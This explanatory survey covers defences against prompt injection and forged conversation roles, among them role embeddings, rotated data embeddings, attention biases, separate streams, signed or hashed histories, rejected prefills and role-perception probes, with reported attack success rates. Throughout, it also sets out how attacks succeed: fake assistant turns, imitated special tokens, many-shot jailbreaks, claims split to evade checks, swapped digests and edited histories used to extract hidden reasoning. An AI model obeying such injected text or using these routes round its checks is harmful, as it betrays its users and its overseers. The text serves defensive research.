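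xᵢ = E[tᵢ] + R[rᵢ]

Here tᵢ is the i-th token and rᵢ is its role. E is the table of token embeddings, and R is a much smaller table with one vector per role.

Suppose the embedding of "delete" is (2, 1), the user vector is (0.5, 0) and the tool vector is (0, −0.5). If the user types "delete", the word enters the model as (2.5, 1). The same word on a web page enters as (2, 0.5). If the page's author puts an imitation role marker in front of the word, the software adds the tool vector to the marker's tokens too, and "delete" still enters as (2, 0.5).

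Role vectors are only as reliable as the software that assigns them. If a user pastes a stranger's document into a chat, the whole message gets the user vector. An invented assistant message sent through an API gets the assistant vector, unless the provider keeps track of what the model wrote. Role vectors therefore mainly defend against text that imitates another role from inside a turn, such as web page text written to look like a user message.

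### Role vectors at the input

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used four role vectors, one each for the system, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The model learns these vectors during fine-tuning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, where each embedding has 4,096 numbers, they add only 16,384 parameters. The idea came from BERT, an earlier language model that used similar vectors to tell two passages apart.

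The researchers tested the method on 208 prompts with an instruction to print "hacked" hidden in the data part. They measured robust accuracy, the share of replies that did not contain the word. Llama-2-13B, trained on ordinary instructions, averaged 50.60% with special delimiters between the parts of the prompt and 66.35% with role vectors. The gain is 15.75 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms, though the paper writes it as 15.75%. On a second benchmark, which also covered jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system message, the average gain was as much as 18.68 points.

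In the most effective attack, the attacker put a fake reply before the new request and used plain words as role labels. The model with delimiters resisted this attack 7.2% of the time. The model with role vectors resisted it 40.4% of the time, so most of the forgeries still worked even though every word in them carried the data vector. After training on injected instructions, some with fabricated replies, both models resisted this attack every time. Role vectors then helped mainly when the attacker put text at both ends of the data, where they raised average robust accuracy from 82.9% to 90.3%.

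### Rotating the embeddings

In *ASIDE*, however, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from added role vectors when they later fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. A linear probe could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy at the input, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about the level of a model without role vectors. The baseline was also strong, since it had delimiters and a prompt explaining which parts were data.

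Their own method rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). In the example above, "delete" would have the embedding (2, 1) in an instruction and (−1, 2) in data. The rotation adds no parameters, and the probe stayed more accurate in later layers than with added vectors.

Zverev and colleagues measured how well the models separated instructions from data by placing the same unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part and ignored it in the data part. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the standard architecture. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. For Llama-2-7B,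 however, one attack success rate rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

The researchers also tested whether the rotation caused the improvement. They gave the tokens of a hidden instruction the unrotated embeddings meant for instructions and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model then followed the hidden instruction almost twice as often. The work on role probes lacks this kind of intervention.

### Repeating the signal inside the model

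Adding the role again in later layers might stop it from fading. In informal experiments on Llama 3 in early 2025, researchers added the model's own embedding of the word "user" to every user token and its embedding of "assistant" to every assistant token, either at the input or in almost every layer. They tested this against a many-shot jailbreak contained in one user message, with made-up labels for the speakers, so the whole invented dialogue received the "user" embedding.

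Before any extra training, the role vectors slowed the increase in the likelihood of a bad reply as more invented exchanges were added, but they also made proper replies less likely. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples removed that side effect. The version with vectors in almost every layer slowed this increase most, followed by the input-only version, and both did better than the same fine-tuning without role vectors.

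Ordinary conversation didn't get worse, but the models benefited less from examples when predicting number sequences, especially with vectors in almost every layer. Some of the protection may come from weaker learning from examples in general. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, described earlier, also flattened the slope in most of their tests without role vectors, so the vectors may not be needed to defend against this attack.

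*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) compared three ways of marking roles under the same adversarial training. The first used delimiters, the second added role vectors at the input, and the third added a separately learned set of role vectors at every layer. Fixed, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against all three. The table shows the results for an attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of tokens.

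| Model | No adversarial training | Delimiters | Vectors at the input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |

The methods differed greatly in ways the fixed attacks had not revealed. An outsider couldn't run this search directly on a closed model, but it better measures how much the models had learned beyond recognising familiar attacks. All the tests used single-turn prompts, so they don't show how the vectors would work in a long agent conversation.

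### Letting roles control attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, added role vectors at the input and also changed the attention mechanism. The score that determines how much position i attends to position j becomes

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

The first term is the usual score, which compares a query vector q with a key vector k of length d. The second depends only on the two tokens' roles. It starts strongly negative when a user or assistant token attends to untrusted text, and training then adjusts it. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores, each would normally get half the attention, but a bias of −5 would reduce the untrusted token's share to 0.7%.

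On three test sets unlike the training data, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded at most 0.03% of the time. When the researchers set the bias to zero in the trained model, the rates rose to 68–90%, compared with 17–24% for the original model. The role vectors were still in place, so on their own they gave this model no protection. But the bias had already provided protection during training, so there was little pressure on the model to learn to use the vectors.

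The near-zero rates are less impressive than they look, because only the injected text in the training examples had the untrusted label, while the document around it counted as trusted. A real application can tell that a web page came from outside but not which sentence in it is an attack. If it labelled the whole page as untrusted, the model could barely read the page it was supposed to summarise. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate text with this label. The method stops a model from reading marked text, which is easier than getting it to use a page's information without following the page's instructions.

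### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with parallel streams, one for each role. At each step, the model reads a token from every input stream and writes a token or a blank in every output stream, so it can start answering while the user is still typing. Each token can draw on earlier steps in all the streams and gets a learned vector for its own stream, as in the first formula. The streams don't need markers between turns, but text in one stream can still sound as if it belongs in another.

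Natural conversations in this format are scarce, so the researchers had language models write the training data. The loss adds up the errors in all the streams:

L = Σₕ (1/|Tₕ|) Σₜ −log p(yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | x)

Here h is a stream, Tₕ is the set of its positions that count toward the loss, yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is its token at step t, and x is the context from all the streams. Dividing by the number of positions gives a short stream the same weight as a long one. Ordinary loss masking counts only the assistant's tokens. If this loss also counts the user's stream, it trains the model directly to write the user's words.

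To test security, Su and colleagues trained each of two Qwen models twice on the same instruction data, once with a single stream and once with separate streams. The data contained no examples of attacks. On one set of injections, separate streams cut the attack success rate from 76.0% to 42.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80.7% to 41.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a secret, attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

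The attacker's text stayed in the user's stream throughout, yet the models followed it in about four in ten cases on the first test. The experiment didn't give tool results their own stream, so it doesn't show whether streams would help a model distinguish a web page's text from the user's.

### Will the model rely on the channel?

An attacker can't forge a role vector, but the vector protects a model only if the model relies on it. In ordinary conversations, the vector, the markers and the style all indicate the same role, so training doesn't require the model to use the vector. The model may rely more on style, which it learned to use in pretraining, before the role vectors existed.

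Training may even teach a model to discard the vectors. Adding them to a network trained without them raises the loss, and the network can lower it again by cancelling them out. This could explain why the role signal faded in the models that Zverev and colleagues probed. Their rotation results show that ordinary training can still lead a model to rely on the channel, though the reliance they found was far from complete.

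*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that models can't perfectly prevent prompt injection if they put instructions and data in a shared embedding space without enforced separation. Part of the argument is that a finite set of training examples can't guarantee the same behavior for every possible wording of an attack. Role vectors don't remove this difficulty, because the model still has to learn from examples how to respond to them.

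A proposed remedy is to train on cases where the channel and the style disagree. If a sentence that sounds like a user's request carries the tool vector, the model has to treat it as data, but if the same sentence carries the user vector, the model has to carry out the request. The model can do well on both only by using the vector. Training must score what the model does, not just whether it can name the source.

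Researchers have only partly tested this. In Kariyappa and Suh's adversarial training, the injected instructions came from other examples in the same dataset, where the model had learned to follow them, so the same kind of sentence was a command under one label and data under another. But the injected instructions always came at the end of the data, and about half followed a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The model could have learned those patterns instead of the role. A stricter test would vary the position and style in both roles, leave one kind of forgery out of training, and then switch only the role vectors. If the model relied on those vectors, its behavior would change.

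Edelman and colleagues reviewed studies of four changes to the architecture: role vectors at the input, role vectors inside the model, separate streams, and position gaps between messages. All the studies reported better resistance to injections, but Edelman and colleagues point out that none tested imitations of special tokens. Two tested forged turns with plain or made-up labels, but copying the model's own markers can be a much stronger attack, as Zhan and colleagues showed on Qwen3-8B.

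## What can the system around the model check?

The software that serves a chat model can identify which text came from a tool, even when the model treats that text as the user's. But it can do this reliably only if applications label the text correctly. In *Preserved thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, Anthropic advises using only tool results to send files that the user wouldn't expect the model to trust.

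### Cleaning the input

The earliest check is to escape or remove text that resembles a role marker. In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, how well escaping worked depended on both the model and the data format. The code around the model can also be open to injection, as Edelman and colleagues found with AgentDojo's standard test software. For more than 60% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, they could build an attack that succeeded before the agent had done anything.

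A filter has to recognise every imitation of a marker, and attackers can choose from many. A filter that checked only for exact markers would miss the alternative spellings that Zhan and colleagues found, which worked almost as well on Llama as real special tokens.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tested two filters that look for the typical form of an injected command, using attacks that told a model to accept a false claim. With either filter in place, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never accepted the claim. When the attacks instead presented the same claim as an accepted fact, without the brackets and emphatic wording that the filters looked for, the model accepted it in 48–50% of turns with a filter and 49% without one.

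Broader patterns cause false alarms. Four older defences, as Giovanny and colleagues implemented them, flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions because they reacted to ordinary phrases such as "peer-reviewed". The team tested each defence on only 20 harmless sessions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Verifying what the assistant said

Cleaning the input doesn't stop an invented assistant message sent through an API, because such a message needs no imitation markers. Russinovich and Salem proposed that the provider either store every conversation itself, which would be expensive, or sign the history cryptographically, which they consider easier to scale.

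To sign a reply, the provider computes a short code with a secret key and sends it with the text. When the developer returns the reply as part of the history, the provider recomputes the code and rejects the message if the codes differ. The code has to cover the earlier conversation as well as the reply. Otherwise someone could move a genuine "yes" from one conversation to another, where it would follow a different question.

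A provider can also refuse assistant text that the developer wrote. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a powerful technique for enforcing formats and keeping a character consistent, but Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills. The error message doesn't include a reason, and Anthropic directs developers to other ways of controlling the format. The change blocks the prefill attacks that worked so well against shallow alignment. Of the Claude 4.5 models that still accepted prefills, Sonnet was due to retire in November 2026 and Opus in January 2027, leaving only Haiku.

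Anthropic's *Create a Message*, its current API reference, describes one exception. If a model breaks off a reply for policy reasons, the developer can pass the unfinished text to another model. The refusal comes with a token that permits one prefill. By default, Anthropic rejects the request if the text doesn't match what the first model wrote. A provider can therefore reject a prefill that its model didn't write.

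Companies between the developer and the model can set their own rules. A Databricks employee posting as stbjelcevic confirmed on a Databricks forum that the company's software rejects requests ending in an assistant message before they reach Claude.

### Checking for edited histories

For Anthropic's newest models, the API also checks part of the conversation history. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer sends back with later requests. The API verifies that the same system prompt, tools and messages still come before each block. If anything has changed, it returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option.

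Anthropic introduced this check to protect Claude's hidden reasoning, not to stop forged turns. A help article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that people could get Claude to print this reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block, then use it to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the check has covered every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since their release on November 9. On Fable 5.1 and the other 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31.

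The check detects edits but not invented exchanges. If a developer begins with an invented exchange and Claude then reasons about it, the thinking block is tied to the invented version and stays valid. If a history has no thinking blocks, the check has nothing to compare. Developers may also add a text turn from another company's model at the end of a conversation. This is useful for switching between providers, but it means that assistant text need not come from Claude.

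Since November 2, Anthropic has also offered to keep conversations on its own servers, so each request contains only the new messages. The feature is in beta and is meant to make requests smaller and faster. Developers can still send their own full history, because the feature is optional and a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

Stricter rules would interfere with ordinary work, because developers edit histories to summarise long conversations, remove passwords or change the available tools. Signatures can also fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that in January 2026, users who moved conversations between cloud platforms received invalid-signature errors. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, warns that enforcement of the check on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

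### What a fingerprint can prove

Giovanny and colleagues studied a different attacker, who tampers with the history stored by an honest application. This attacker can write to the stored history, retrieved documents or the current prompt, but can't access the model's weights or the checking software's keys. The threat model excludes dishonest control software in the application itself. But a developer who sends an invented history through an API usually controls that software, so a fingerprint stored by the developer can't protect the provider from that developer.

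The system around the model can check the integrity of the conversation history, which helps protect a website from visitors who forge earlier turns. Giovanny and colleagues cite a survey of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins sent conversation histories without any integrity check, and forging the history made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

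The main check computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the messages so far:

d = H(m₁, …, mₜ)

H is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two different histories with the same digest. The software stores the history's digest d after each turn and recomputes it before the model reads the history. If the stored and recomputed digests differ, the software restores the last unaltered version.

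The paper's coverage theorem concerns attacks that need only one change in one place. According to the theorem, the digest catches every change to the stored history and never flags an unchanged history, and a second check catches outside content if the record of its source is missing or wrong. The second check doesn't help if an attacker takes over a trusted source, because the record will look correct. Most of the theorem follows from the definitions and the properties of the hash function, so it is mainly useful for showing which check covers which attack.

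A second theorem describes how an attacker can get around these checks by splitting a false claim into pieces that are each unaltered and properly sourced, which the model may then put together. The checks flagged none of the 120 sessions that tested this. Gemini accepted the claim in 19.5% of turns when it came in three pieces and in 34.1% when it came in ten.

In tests, the digest check detected all 126 altered histories on each of two models and flagged none of 600 clean sessions. The results had to match across models because the check doesn't use the model. When the attacker also replaced the stored digest, the check detected none of 20 altered histories. A signature would avoid this weakness as long as the attacker didn't have the key.

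Catching the changes made little difference to the models' behavior because these attacks rarely worked even without the check. Two models accepted the false claim in 0.1–5.6% of turns without the check, depending on the model and the attack, and in 0–4.7% with it. Giovanny and colleagues did not test the forged agreements from the Microsoft study, which were far more effective.

The checks also increased response time by more than the 5% limit set as a target, with a median increase of 11.6% on one model and 13.8% on the other. Computing a digest takes microseconds, so much of the delay probably came from ordinary variation in the hosted models' response times.

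### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

Forged text inside a tool result leaves the history intact, so checking signatures won't reveal it. Edelman and colleagues designed a detector for this case that compares the role the software assigned to the text with the role the model seems to perceive. They tested it on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B.

They first generated conversations of random tokens, so the content did not indicate the speaker, and formatted them in each model's own template, with real special tokens around every message. They then ran the model on about 87,000 of these conversations and trained a linear probe on its activations from every layer. The probe learned to distinguish tokens in tool messages from tokens in user and assistant messages.

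When the model later reads a real tool result, the probe scores each token according to how strongly the model seems to treat it as something other than tool output. The detector keeps the highest score:

S = maxₜ (w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the model's internal state at token t, and w and b come from training. If S is above a threshold, the detector flags the tool result.

Using the highest score prevents an attacker from hiding a forgery in a long document. If 50 forged tokens score 0.9 and 950 genuine ones score 0.01, the average is about 0.05. Adding another 9,000 genuine tokens would lower the average to about 0.01, but the highest score would still be 0.9.

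The test set contained 2,156 clean runs and thousands of attacks, ranging from misleading content alone to complete imitations of the template. Edelman and colleagues counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. On both models, the detector could catch more than 99% of these with no false alarms.

Edelman and colleagues compared the new detector with three other kinds of probe at false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. Low rates matter because even at 1%, an agent that reads 1,000 tool results a day would raise ten false alarms a day. The first probe was the best of more than 100 versions trained on single passages, following Ye and colleagues' method. They trained the other two directly on injected and clean conversations, but only one of them on examples with forged markers. All three did worse than the new detector, even though the two trained on injections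 had seen attacks similar to those in the test.

A probe trained on attacks may learn what those particular attacks look like, as the models in the earlier training studies did. The role detector avoids this problem because its training data contains no attacks. The comparison with Ye and colleagues' method suggests that training on whole conversations also helps, possibly because the probe has to follow changes of speaker.

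Asking the model who sent each passage is less reliable than using the role detector, because an injection can include an instruction to attribute everything to a tool. The detector caught every attack that included this instruction. It also takes much less compute, because it uses activations the model computes anyway, while each question requires the model to generate another answer.

The result of more than 99% depends on choosing the best threshold for the test data, so a threshold set in advance would probably do slightly worse. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who could query the detector might find text that fools the model without raising the detector's score. Saved chat transcripts would be a hard test for false alarms, because a tool can legitimately return them and they contain text in a user's voice.

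The detector catches only role spoofing. If a web page tells an agent to forward the user's email and the agent obeys while correctly treating the page as tool output, the detector misses the attack because the true and perceived roles match. It would also miss an invented assistant message sent through an API, because the software has labelled that message as the assistant's and the detector examines only tool results.

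### Probes already in use

Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, these probes flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. They can therefore catch an injection that doesn't try to impersonate the user, but they have to classify whether text looks like an attack. Edelman and colleagues' detector doesn't need that classification because the software already has the correct role for the text.

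The table shows how often attacks succeeded in two settings when the models reasoned before answering. In computer use, the model operates a graphical interface directly.

| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
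| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |

For Opus 4.8, the probes cut successful attacks by about 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. They barely helped Mythos 5 in coding, where the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. In the coding tests, it had practised on earlier models, so the coding results don't show how well the probes would work against an attacker trained to evade them.

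These rates aren't comparable with the 99% for the role detector, because Anthropic's tests covered many kinds of injection and counted attacks that got past both the model and the probes. The results also don't show how often the probes flag harmless tool results. Running the probes on Edelman and colleagues' forged conversations would be informative, because about two-thirds of the injected requests there were for routine tasks, which may look less like attacks.

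Some checks act on what the model does after reading. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In browser tests with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, it reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. No attack succeeded against the three newer models. The tests measured both layers together, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

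Other rules rely on where text came from. Since October 2026, the web-fetching tool in one of Anthropic's agent services has opened only addresses that have already appeared in places such as a user's message or a search result, and not those that appear only in the model's own output. If an injection causes the model to add private data to a web address, the tool will refuse to open it, whatever role the model gave to the injected text. But the tool also accepts addresses found on pages it has already fetched, so an attacker's page can still lead the agent to another page.

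### Open weights, real users and the user role

Whoever runs the model controls all of these checks, so someone who downloads open weights can leave them out. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into open-weight models, so that a model would reject any history without a valid signature. But people with the weights can also retrain the model, and training it to stop rejecting unsigned text might be no harder than removing Llama-2's refusals was in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

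Checks on roles and history can't help when a real user asks for something dangerous. The request has the right role, the history is genuine and the model correctly attributes the request to the user. The provider then has to rely on the model's refusal or on a separate content filter.

They also don't change what the model writes in the user's role. Chat services add an assistant header that keeps most outsiders from sampling user turns, but anyone who can omit the header will get the same user messages as before.
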